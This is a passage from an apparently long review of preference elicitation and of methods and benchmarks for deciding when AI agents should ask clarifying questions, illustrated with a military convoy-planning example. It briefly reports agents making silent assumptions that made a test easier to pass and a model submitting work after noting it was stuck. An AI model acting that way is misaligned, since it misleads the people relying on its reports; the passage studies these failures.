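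When there are many plans, the system can build the set greedily. It starts with the best single plan, then repeatedly adds the plan that most raises the expected utility of the respondent's pick. In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) state the familiar guarantee that this set has at least 63% of the value of the best set. The guarantee requires that returns diminish and that an extra option never does harm. Both conditions hold when answers are error-free. With a constant error rate, returns still diminish, but adding a bad plan can do harm because the respondent may pick it by mistake. With logistic errors, returns need not diminish, so De Toni and colleagues build the set as if there were no errors and rely on the bound above.

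The 63% guarantee covers only the choice of options within one question, not the order of several questions. It applies to the total value of the set rather than the improvement over acting now, so a set can satisfy it and still be useless as a question. A planning staff with a dozen plans has only 66 pairs to consider, so its computer can check them all.

### Choices, adjustments and open questions

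To learn the leader's weights, the system could ask the leader to choose between plans, to adjust a number until two plans seem equally good, or to answer an open question. The figures in the table assume error-free answers, and the effort scores come from a 2025 experiment discussed below.

| Form | Example | Effort | Information gain | Value for this decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Plan A or plan B? | 1 | 0.92 bits | 1.67 days |
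| Adjustment | How many days could plan B take before you would prefer plan A? | 1.15 | 1.58 bits | 1.67 days |
| Open question | How should we weigh damage to ships against delay? | Unknown | 0 to 1.58 bits about the weight | 0 to 1.67 days |

The adjustment reveals the weight exactly, since the leader would answer 12, 15 or 25 days. But this decision depends only on whether the weight is above 10, which the choice already reveals.

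Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, tested a program that decides when to use each of the first two forms. QUIVER searches for designs that balance several goals, and it can use its budget to evaluate designs or to ask questions. A choice uses 1 unit of the budget and an adjustment uses 1.15. The difference is based on an experiment by Haidinger and colleagues, in which adjustments took 83 roofing professionals about 15% more time and effort than choices. It is unknown whether the figure would be similar for a head of government.

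QUIVER asks for an adjustment rather than a choice when the extra information outweighs the extra effort. In the ship example, an adjustment would yield 73% more information for 15% more effort, so QUIVER would ask for it, even though the choice is just as valuable and takes less effort. The rule makes more sense when the system is likely to use the weights for many later decisions that aren't yet known.

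On the hardest test problem, QUIVER's final design fell short of the best possible one by 2.82 on average. A version that asked nothing fell short by 3.77, and versions that used only choices or only adjustments both fell short by 3.90. Burnat reports a 25% improvement over asking nothing, but there were only five runs per method, and the standard deviation of QUIVER's results was 1.4. The single-form versions also picked their pairs of designs at random, whereas QUIVER picked pairs in which it estimated that either design was equally likely to be preferred. Its advantage over them might come from better pairs rather than from mixing the two forms of question. On easier problems every version did almost perfectly, including the one that asked nothing.

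All of QUIVER's respondents were simulated. To imitate fatigue, Burnat ran one test that penalized each adjustment more heavily than the last. As the simulated fatigue grew stronger, QUIVER asked fewer questions, falling from 159 to 70, and its average shortfall rose from zero to 0.14. Real fatigue would probably also make the answers less accurate, but the test did not include this.

Burnat did not test open questions. Their value is hard to estimate because the system has no simple model for predicting a free-text answer, and they take more thought from the leader. But an open question can reveal a concern that the system has no weight for. For example, a leader might reply that two of the ships fly a neutral country's flag and that damage to either would end that country's support. No comparison between days and ships would reveal this. It seems sensible to ask one open question early,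 when it is unclear what matters to the leader, and to use comparisons after that.

A system can also make comparisons easier or richer. Vendrov and colleagues propose showing only a few attributes of each option, which would spare a leader from reading two complete plans. In *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023) have the system ask whether the user would like something funnier or less funny than the films on the screen. A planning system could ask whether the leader wants a more or less cautious plan, but it would first have to learn what the leader means by "cautious".

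Choosing from a larger set of options also reveals more about a person's preferences. De Toni and colleagues simulated rejected loan applicants choosing between ways to get the decision reversed. Sets of four options generally led to better final advice than pairs after the same number of questions. The simulation did not account for the extra reading, which could be considerable for a leader comparing four military plans.

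### Building comparisons instead of searching for them

Most systems choose a comparison by scoring pairs from a fixed list. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the best pair directly. They represent the respondent's ideal option as an unknown point in space and assume that people prefer options closer to that point. The two options in the best pair lie on either side of the system's current estimate of the point, along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain. The respondent is then equally likely to choose either option, and both answers reduce the uncertainty where it is greatest.

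The remaining problem is how different the two options should be. Nadagouda and colleagues assume that people answer unreliably when options are almost identical or have too little in common to compare easily, so their method chooses options that are moderately different. This would be a useful correction to the question about ten ships and 35 days, which the logistic model treats as very easy because the stakes are large. A real leader might find such a remote trade harder to judge than the choice between plans A and B.

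If the system can only use existing options, it looks for pairs close to the ideal one and scores only those. On synthetic data, and on one user's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, this performed about as well as scoring every pair and took much less time. Saving computing time matters when tuning a robot with endless possible settings, but much less when a leader is choosing among five plans, because the leader's time is far scarcer than the computer's. The method also maximizes information gain, so it can still produce a well-spaced question that is irrelevant to the decision.

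### When there may be no fixed weights to find

All these methods assume that the respondent already has weights for the questions to uncover. But a leader who has never had to trade ships against days may form a view only when the system asks. Schrift, Netzer and Kivetz found that consumers sometimes make a choice harder for themselves by giving too much weight to small drawbacks of the better option, and may even switch to the option they had liked less. Bıyık and colleagues asked their participants to rank what mattered to them before the first comparison, to encourage consistent answers. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about people who have not yet made up their minds.

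Viappiani and Boutilier accept that people often construct preferences while deciding, but argue that a system still has to find out what those preferences are. This is convincing if the leader's preference lasts once it has formed. The system can check by asking about the same trade-off in another form before a major decision, though that uses up a second question. If the two answers disagree, the system should become less certain about the preference rather than average the answers into a precise figure.

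Some respondents may also be unable to choose. Bıyık and colleagues found that simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they could say that two options were about equal. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) separates indifference from indecision, which an "about equal" button does not. The system has permission to use either plan A or plan B if a leader is indifferent between them, but not if the leader cannot compare them.

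Another difficulty is that people's choices depend on what else is on offer. *Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) describes shoppers who can buy a mediocre product for $10, a good one for $15 or an excellent one for $20. They tend to take the good one. If the mediocre product is replaced with an outstanding one for $25, they are more likely to take the excellent one. The logistic model rules this out, because under it the relative odds of choosing any two options never depend on the other options.

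In the ship example, suppose the system adds plan C, which takes 30 days and damages no ships. Plan A is now best if a ship is worth less than 10 days and plan C is best if it is worth more, so plan B is never the only best plan. A leader might still pick B just because it looks like a sensible compromise, but the system would treat that choice as a mistake or as evidence that the leader values a ship at about 10 days.

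Kleinberg and colleagues prove that such habits need not make preferences much harder to learn. If someone always picks the middle option on a single scale, the number of questions needed to predict all their choices grows at the same rate as for someone who always picks the highest. The proof assumes that the habit is perfectly consistent. The simplest precaution is to offer pairs, which have no middle option, although larger sets provide more information.

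The way options are presented also affects which one people choose. Andersson, Carlson and Wengström (2021), in *Differences Attract*, found that people were more likely to choose an option when added alternatives widened the range on that option's strongest attribute. The effect was weaker when the options appeared as numbers instead of graphs, or when people had to wait before answering. A planning system could easily show numbers, but a forced wait is harder to justify because the system is meant to save the respondent's time.

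A group's decision can also depend on how its members' preferences are combined. Suppose three leaders are choosing between plans A and B, and they value a ship at 2, 12 and 12 days. Two of them prefer plan B, so a vote would choose B, but their average of 8.67 days favours plan A. No further question about ships and days can settle whether the group should vote or average. With more plans and more concerns, majorities may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single set of weights could reproduce.

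Kleinberg and colleagues model a population as a mixture of people with different habits of choice. They show that a system can often infer those habits even when each answer comes from a random member. Their approach describes the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. A planning system should probably keep a separate estimate of each leader's preferences and check whether they would all favour the same plan. If the three leaders valued a ship at 2, 5 and 8 days, all would prefer plan A, and the system would not need to combine their weights. If they favour different plans, the most useful question may be which of them has the authority to decide.

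## How language-model agents detect that an instruction is ambiguous

The methods described so far choose among questions that someone has already thought of. A language-model agent usually starts with only an instruction and some files, so it has to notice that something is missing before it can rank any questions. Agents often fail to notice. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), two coding agents received the same instruction to use a signal-to-noise ratio "in [7,50]". One took the range literally, while the other's more conservative reading made the resulting test easier to pass. Neither agent asked what the range meant or mentioned that it had made a choice.

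Some gaps in an instruction don't need a question. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of instructions for kitchen robots, calls an instruction ambiguous if some step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong one may have bad consequences. "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous in a kitchen with three cups but not in a kitchen with one. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) counts an instruction as ambiguous only if carrying it out safely would require a question or a risky guess. "Clean the room" is vague but doesn't count as ambiguous, because its possible readings don't conflict.

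### Testing which gaps matter

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) find out which gaps in an instruction matter by deleting details from instructions for office work, coding and tool use, then running agents several times on each incomplete version. A gap is "outcome-critical" if the agents always fail, "divergent" if they sometimes succeed and the results vary, and "benign" if they reliably fill it in. They discard deletions that merely create a different task that makes sense on its own. The finished benchmark has 285 incomplete instructions.

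The agents could ask questions of a simulated user who knew the missing details. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 47% of the time without questions and 78% with them, compared with 100% when the instructions were complete. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs and improved about as much overall, but only about half as much per question. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its runs and improved less. The agents differed a lot in how readily they asked, and none did as well as with complete instructions.

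Pu and colleagues also found that a vague phrase can be harder for agents to handle than a missing one. When a file's name was replaced with "the file", agents often guessed confidently and got it wrong, whereas they sometimes noticed more easily when the name was deleted. If this carries over to military orders, "use the usual route" may be more dangerous than an order that doesn't mention a route.

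Most agents guess unless given a hint that a request may be ambiguous. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave four models ambiguous requests for facts, database searches and charts. For example, "senior" employees could mean the oldest, the highest in rank or the longest-serving. GPT-5.4 avoided both wrong assumptions and wasted questions in only 20–36% of conversations, depending on the type of request. Telling it to ask whenever it detected ambiguity reduced its wrong assumptions about factual questions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but it then repeated itself 1.8 times per conversation, and the conversations became more than twice as long.

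### Asking when confidence is low

The simplest method is to have the model state its confidence and ask a question whenever it is below a threshold such as 90%. This needs no list of possible facts and hardly any computation. Its weakness is that the right threshold depends on what is at stake and how much a question would disrupt the human.

Dong and colleagues use two guessing games to show that a single confidence threshold cannot determine when an agent should stop asking questions. A correct guess at an animal scores 1 point, and a correct medical diagnosis scores 10. At 90% confidence, even a perfect answer would add on average only 0.1 points to the animal game, but a full point to the diagnosis. If each question deducts 0.2 points, the agent should stop asking about the animal but may have reason to keep questioning the patient.

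In an example diagnosis game, an agent using the threshold rule stopped at 90% confidence with the wrong diagnosis, while an agent that estimated the expected value of information (EVOI) asked a few more questions and got it right. In an example animal-guessing game, the EVOI agent stopped at 55% confidence with the correct guess, while the threshold agent asked nine more questions and made the same guess.

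Tuning the confidence threshold helps, but it has to be redone for every task and every change in the penalty for asking a question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best simple rule was a 90% threshold when the penalty was lowest. As the penalty rose, the best rule became asking a fixed five questions, then a 50% threshold, and finally asking no questions. A model's stated confidence can also be wrong. The models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where accuracy mattered more.

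### Comparing several interpretations

An agent can't tell from low confidence alone why it is unsure. If someone asks when "the bridge" opened, the agent may be unsure because there are two bridges or because it doesn't know the date. The user can say which bridge they meant, but they presumably don't know the date.

*Clarify When Necessary* (2023) separates the two cases with a method called INTENT-SIM. The model writes a clarifying question, samples several plausible user answers, and groups those that mean the same thing. It then measures the spread of the answers with the entropy formula given earlier. If nearly all of them point to one bridge, the request is probably clear and the agent's doubt is about something else.

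Dutta and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sample eight interpretations of an instruction and ask a question when the entropy of those interpretations exceeded 0.5. The share of conversations without a mistake or a wasted question stayed within about 2 percentage points of what GPT-5.4 achieved with no method. Instructions refined on examples of the model's own bad conversations worked better, raising that share by 8 to 12 points.

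Entropy also counts differences that don't affect the task. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether different answers would lead a coding agent to write programs that behave differently. It first collects candidate questions over several rounds and gives each one two plausible answers. It drops questions that are irrelevant or that the user's instructions already settle. For each remaining question, it writes three programs assuming the first answer and three assuming the second, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if at least two programs in each group agree with each other and the two groups produce different results on some input.

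Writing three programs per answer matters because a bug alone can make two programs differ. ClarifyGPT, an older method that compares programs written from the original instructions, asks many needless questions because of such bugs. With a limit of five questions per task, an average of 45% of CONTRA's questions across four models matched ones the benchmark's designers considered necessary, compared with 17% of ClarifyGPT's. CONTRA asked 38% of the necessary questions, and ClarifyGPT asked 28%.

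A planning system could apply the same test by drawing up one plan for each possible answer and dropping the question if the plans are the same. This removes questions with an EVOI of zero, but it doesn't rank the rest. For example, the date format in a report and the account that receives a payment both change a program's output, but getting the account wrong usually does more harm.

### Training agents to ask

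Developers can also train a model to recognize when it should ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding and database tasks with 1,131 "blockers", details that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Most blockers become apparent only after the agent has started work. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" looks clear until the agent opens the racing database and finds no definition of "quick".

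The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines the share of blockers the agent asks about (recall) with the share of its questions that concern a blocker (precision):

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives it a combined score of 14.5%. Models that solved 75–89% of the tasks with complete information solved 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. The drop is this large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, so the reasons for failure are more informative than the size of the drop. GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck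 and then submitted its work anyway.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding it for good questions. It gained 0.3 for each question about a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of blockers it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks it had not seen before. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about noticing gaps.

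The reward treats every blocker as equally important, which is reasonable when a single missed blocker ruins the task. A commander's questions vary much more in importance. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a 2026 conference paper, instead rewards questions that reduce the agent's uncertainty about the user's goal. Its agents completed more tasks while asking very few extra questions. However, rewarding information gain can favour questions that are irrelevant to the decision, as with the eight relief agencies.

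### Estimating EVOI by simulating the answers

Dong and colleagues have the language model supply the numbers that the EVOI formula needs. At each turn, their agent goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a few candidate questions. In the guessing games it writes five.
2. It assigns a probability to each possible fact or preference, and the agent calculates the expected score of acting now.
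3. For each question, the model predicts the reply it would get under each possibility. This gives the probability of each reply.
4. The agent adds each simulated reply to the conversation, has the model estimate the probabilities again, and calculates the expected score of the best action.
5. The agent uses those scores to work out each question's EVOI, then applies the stopping rule described earlier.

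They tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. They report that, without any tuning, it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On flight recommendations, GPT-4.1 did as well with an average of 1.5 questions chosen this way as with a fixed four.

"Matched" overstates some of these results. At the lowest penalty per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 on the guessing games with the EVOI method and 14.40 when it always asked the maximum number of questions. The method lost more clearly with Gemini, falling 0.90 and 0.96 points behind at the two highest penalties. At the highest, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The method asks a question only when it estimates that the benefit will exceed the penalty, so with accurate estimates it would do at least as well on average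 as an agent that never asks. The model must therefore have overestimated how much the answers would help.

Step 4 is a possible cause. Under Bayes' rule, the updated probabilities, averaged over the possible replies, must equal the current probability. A language model that estimates them afresh after each reply may not follow this rule. Suppose the planning system puts the chance that the governor made no promise at 30%, and it considers asking what colour the governor's car is. The model predicts "black" or "white" with equal probability. It lowers the chance of no promise to 10% after "black" and 20% after "white", only because its estimates become more confident as the conversation gets longer. The short road then has an expected loss of 1 or 2, or 1.5 on average, compared with 2.8 for acting now. The question therefore seems to reduce the expected loss by 1.3, even though it is useless.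 The system could catch this error by checking whether the updated probabilities average 30%, since here they average 15%.

Simulation can still help models that ask poor questions on their own. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Battleship in which one player can ask a partner about the hidden ships before firing. Many language models asked less informative questions than people did. The small model Llama-4-Scout won 8% of games against humans on its own, and 82% when a program helped choose its questions and shots by simulating possible boards. Battleship is an easy case, though, because a program can generate every kind of board the rules allow.

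### Asking first or being corrected later

In most real tasks, nobody can list everything a user might want. REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, has the model write a few interpretations in ordinary language and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The method rescales the scores to add up to one and uses them as the model's belief about what the user wants. After each reply, the model can drop interpretations or add new ones.

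To weigh asking against acting and perhaps being corrected, REVOIR's question-answering version estimates the value of acting roughly as

$$V_{\text{act}} \approx R(b) + \bigl(1 - \max_n w_n\bigr) \sum_n w_n \bigl[R(b_n) - C_n\bigr].$$

Here $R(b)$ is the expected reward of acting on the current belief, and $w_n$ is the weight of interpretation $n$. If interpretation $n is right, the user's correction takes effort $C_n$ and changes the belief to $b_n$. The factor in front of the sum is a rough estimate of the chance that the user will correct the agent. If the most likely interpretation has a weight of 0.7, REVOIR assumes a 30% chance. It asks a question only if the expected reward after the answer, minus the effort of reading and answering, is higher than $V_{\text{act}}$.

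When the action is irreversible, the second term is zero, because the system could still learn from a correction what the user meant but could not make a second attempt. Suppose an officer who sees the convoy set off on the short road can still turn it back, for a total loss of 3 including the officer's time. Asking first has a loss of 1 every time. Setting off and waiting for a correction has a loss of 3 in the 30% of cases with no promise, or 0.9 on average, so it is slightly better than asking. If nobody can turn the convoy back, the best plan without asking is the long road, with an expected loss of 2.8, so the system should ask.

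In one setting with simulated users, a small model using REVOIR asked an average of 4.4 questions when its first answer was final. When the user could correct that answer, it asked 2.2 questions and received 1.3 corrections. An agent that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold asked more questions when corrections were possible, 9.9 instead of 3.9, because its rule doesn't account for them.

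Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone who avoids dairy but hasn't said so. It satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In those tests, the model could first read examples of other users' preferences. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50–52%, about as many as an agent that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions.

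When GPT-5.4-mini was left to decide whether to ask, it asked for very few clarifications at reasoning settings above "low", and its answers improved little. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether it has understood the request. If a commander sets a planning system to its most thorough mode, the system may not check its assumptions any more often.

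Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the problem by answering several interpretations at once. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions, and answers like this beat every interactive method on the benchmark. A planning system can do the same while it is still giving advice, by showing the commander one plan for each reading of an order. But it has to choose one reading before it sends out a convoy, which can take only one road.

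### Do agents ask about the facts that matter?

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation of a planning staff. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, assigning nurses and scheduling aircraft. The agent receives a short request and a set of records that are incomplete or out of date. An operator knows what has changed today, for example that a truck broke down this morning or that a nurse's certificate has lapsed. The agent can question the operator, use a solver (an optimization program), and submit a plan.

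The solver also measures how much each hidden fact matters. Let $\ell(x; \theta)$ be the loss from plan $x$ in situation $\theta$, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. If $\theta_0$ is the situation without the hidden fact and $\theta_1$ is the situation with it, the regret from not knowing the fact is

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell(x; \theta_0),\, \ell(x; \theta_1)\}.$$

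This is minimax regret applied to a single fact. The regret is zero when the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be, even if the fact is bad news. In a sweet factory, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so its regret is zero. A change in the price of maltose does change the best recipe, so an agent that doesn't ask about it loses money it could have kept.

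The regret can also depend on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vehicles, an unwritten 25-minute limit on each ride does not change the best plan by itself, but it has a regret of 0.141 once the agent knows the other hidden facts. This is similar to the case of the governor and the mines, where the value of one answer depends on another.

Many of the facts that matter have a "twin", a fact of the same kind that makes no difference. In the vehicle task, the best plan changes because vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't affect it. An agent that understands its own plan should ask about vehicle 1 more often than vehicle 2. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent can't learn all the constraints by asking "any other constraints?"

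To find out how people answer, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. A standard simulated user left the fact out only 7% of the time. The human replies weaken the case for acting first and waiting to be corrected. Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, then tested four models with it on all 43 tasks.

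| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Relevant facts learned | Irrelevant twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were infeasible. Most of the failures therefore came from missing information rather than poor planning. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins, so they only slightly favoured the relevant facts. This preference disappeared on the 17 large tasks that the solver could solve exactly, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

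The comparison with twins is a little unfair to the agents. The solver already has vehicle 2's return time of 10:40, but the agent has to ask for it. An answer of 9:00 might have changed the plan, so asking could have been sensible. Even an ideal agent would ask about some twins. The infeasible plans are harder to excuse, because the agents knew their first plan would be carried out and scored.

The 58–98% range is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once. It may also be too pessimistic. DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible 33% of the time in the human sessions, but with the simulated operator it failed on 16 of 24 tasks, including the 22 used in the human sessions. The two experiments used different solvers and settings, so the operator may not explain the whole difference. Even if only a third of first plans were infeasible, that would still be far too many for a headquarters.

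Rejections helped the agents recover, reducing the average loss from 0.60–0.98 to 0.42–0.62 after up to two revisions. GLM-5.3 Flash improved a great deal while asking almost no questions, because it learned from each rejection that something was wrong. A staff officer reviewing draft plans could provide the same help, but only before the convoy leaves, and each draft takes some of the officer's attention.

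### Possibilities the agent never considers

With all these methods, an agent cannot judge the value of a question about a possibility it has never generated. Suppose that this morning the district closed the short road to armed vehicles, and that the convoy has an armed escort, but the planning system has considered only whether the governor made a promise. If it becomes 95% sure of the promise, it will pass any reasonable confidence threshold without having considered the closure. If it samples eight interpretations, all eight may omit the closure, and the system will mistake their agreement for evidence that the instruction is clear.

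An EVOI calculation misses the same gap. The system's belief doesn't include the closure, which therefore has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it. If the system considers asking whether armed vehicles can use the road, every simulated officer says yes, so no reply changes the plan and the question appears to have no value. Training helps only if the model has learned to look for such gaps, and benchmarks test only for gaps that their designers thought to include.

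The results reported so far are little help in judging how serious this problem is, because researchers often remove it in advance. Dong and colleagues gave their agent a list of 100 animals or 15 diseases that always included the right one. CONTRA is a better guide because it had to generate its own questions. After discovery and filtering, its list contained about half of the necessary questions, and it asked 38% of all the necessary ones. Better ranking could close some of that gap, but it could not recover the half that never reached the list.

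Inspecting the environment before asking helps a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in database tasks when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when Trinh and colleagues showed it just the written task. Repeated brainstorming also helps. CONTRA found most of its useful candidates within about four rounds, and part of each round ignored the existing list so that earlier ideas would not limit new ones. The brainstorming also produced many more useless candidates, which later checks had to remove.

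A planning system can also generate questions from its own plan. For each record the plan relies on, it can change the value and have a solver check whether the plan still works. If the plan fails when a bridge closes or a truck is missing, the system can consider asking whether the bridge is open or the truck is available. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank questions in this way but have not tested it. In their benchmark, 48% of the hidden facts changed a number and 18% took something out of use, so this search might find up to two-thirds of them. Another 25% were new constraints, such as the closure to armed vehicles, and most of those have no record to change.

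For these, the system may have to ask an open question. It could reserve some probability for problems it hasn't considered, though the figure would be a guess. Suppose it reserves 10%, and estimates that such a problem would cause a loss of 10 and that the officer would mention it half the time. If a warning would let the system avoid the whole loss, asking "Has anything else changed on this route?" is worth 0.5. That doesn't justify interrupting the officer if the interruption counts as a loss of 1. But if the system is already going to ask the officer about the governor's promise, adding one more line to the message probably counts as a loss of much less than 0.5.

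## Setting a question budget and sharing one person among many agents

The examples so far took the harm of an interruption as given. In practice, a designer has to set a penalty for each interruption or a cap on the number of questions before knowing which questions will come up.

### Caps and prices

A cap on questions implies a judgment about how much harm an interruption does. Suppose that on a crisis morning a planning system has six questions for a commander, worth 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that no answer changes the value of another question. With a cap of two, it asks the questions worth 6 and 5 and leaves out the one worth 4. A rule to ask only questions worth more than 4 would have selected the same two. By choosing the cap, the designer has in effect decided that a third interruption would do at least 4 units of harm. If that seems far too high, the cap is too tight.

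Weitzman's 1974 economics paper *Prices vs. Quantities* compares a tax on pollution with a limit on it. A planner who knows everything can get the same result from either, but the results differ when the planner has to set the tax or limit before the polluter learns the true costs. The designer of a question budget is in the same position, because the system learns how valuable its questions are only when it is in use.

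Let $s$ be how much less each further question is worth than the one before, $m$ how much more harm it does, and $\sigma^2$ how much the value of the questions varies from day to day (as a variance). Rewritten for questions, Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a price over a cap is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(s - m)}{2s^2}.$$

A price is better than a cap if the value of each further question falls faster than its harm rises, and a cap is better if the harm rises faster. Suppose half of all mornings are crises like the one above and the other half are quiet, with questions worth only 3, 2 and 1. The table shows the average net benefit per morning.

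| Harm done by questions | Best single price | Best single cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 each | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 each for the first two, 10 for each one after that | 4.5 | 6 |

When every question does the same harm, setting a minimum value of 2.5 per question lets the system ask one question on a quiet morning and four in a crisis, which no single cap can do. When a third question would do serious harm, a minimum high enough to prevent it in a crisis also blocks every question on a quiet morning. A cap of two prevents the third question and still allows questions on a quiet morning.

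A commander probably resembles the second case. In a crisis, the system's questions are worth more but the commander has less time for them, so a fixed price would let through the most questions when the commander has the least time to answer. Weitzman shows that this kind of correlation favours limits. He also suspects that a badly chosen price leads to disaster more often than a badly chosen limit.

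The designer can also combine a price with a limit. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, points out that the combination must do at least as well as either alone, since each alone is a special case of it. The paper also considers carrying unused allowances forward, which for a planning system would mean saving Monday's questions for Tuesday. In its two-period model, this always does worse on average than the better of a fixed price and a fixed limit. If harm rises steeply with the number of questions in a day, saved questions may pile up on a bad day. If it doesn't, a price already gives the system the flexibility it needs. The model is about pollution permits, so it is only suggestive here.

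### What caps cost in practice

Zhang and colleagues tested caps on eight language models in four customer-service settings: a retailer, an airline, a telecom company and an online shop. The customers were simulated, and gave details only when asked. To measure the burden on them, Zhang and colleagues add up a cost for every optional question:

$$A = \sum_q \left[1 + \left(1 - \frac{r_q}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v_q}{10}\right)\right].$$

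Here $r_q$ is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and $v_q$ is how worthwhile it is to ask, from 0 to 10. A language model assigns both scores without seeing the reply. A question about the governor's promise that scored 16 for readability and 8 for value would use 1.4 units of the budget. Asking the officer to confirm the town's name might score 18 and 1, and would use 2 units.

As a check, two professional annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. The value score accounted for almost all of this agreement. It alone matched their judgments 74% of the time, while the readability score did little better than chance. The annotators only read transcripts, though, and a person who has to answer the questions may feel differently.

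| Cap | Reduction in attention cost | Task reward lost (out of 100) | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The capped agents kept 86–94% of the 49 points they earned with unlimited questions, but this overstates how well caps work because agents that asked nothing already earned about 35 points. By the fairer measure in the last column, a cap of one question lost half the benefit of asking.

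The study also estimates that the questions agents asked beyond a cap of three earned only 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. A cap of three therefore suits a user who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention.

No single cap on questions suits every model. On the telecom tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When Zhang and colleagues deducted three points for each unit of attention, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention they used by only 16%.

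The caps limited the number of messages, and each message could contain several questions. In the online shop, one message could ask about size, colour and price together, and a cap of one message kept 93% of the gain from asking, compared with 20–35% in the other three settings. A capped system would probably send a commander's staff longer messages.

Caps helped much less in a research task, where the simulated user held up to 20 clues and usually gave one per question. Caps of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 16% on average and lowered reward by 3.1 points. If a planning system needs many separate facts that only one officer knows, a tight cap will probably do more harm than it did in customer service.

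### Why approvals need a separate budget

Some exchanges are compulsory, such as checking a customer's identity or getting a commander's permission to move a force. EVOI is a poor guide to these because it measures only the value of the information in a reply, and the reply also serves as permission.

If approvals and optional questions shared one budget, a system that used it up on optional questions could not get permission to act, and one that saved it for approvals would have to guess at everything else. The capped customer-service agents averaged 3.7 compulsory exchanges per session, so a shared cap of three would often have run out before they asked any optional questions. A shared cap would also reward a system for deciding that an action didn't need approval, though approval requests are the ones a commander would least want it to skip.

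Zhang and colleagues' exemption for compulsory exchanges does not cover a message that adds an optional question. Otherwise, an agent could attach a question to every approval without penalty. For a planning system, it might be fairer to count only the extra reading, because the approval has already interrupted the commander.

Compulsory exchanges still take up the respondent's time. When Zhang and colleagues counted each one as a unit of attention, the savings from caps of one, two and three questions shrank to 38%, 27% and 17%. Even if approvals have a separate budget, whoever decides how heavily to weigh the respondent's attention should take them into account, because after a commander has dealt with six approvals in a morning, the next optional question probably does more harm than usual.

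### Checking a question against what people have already said

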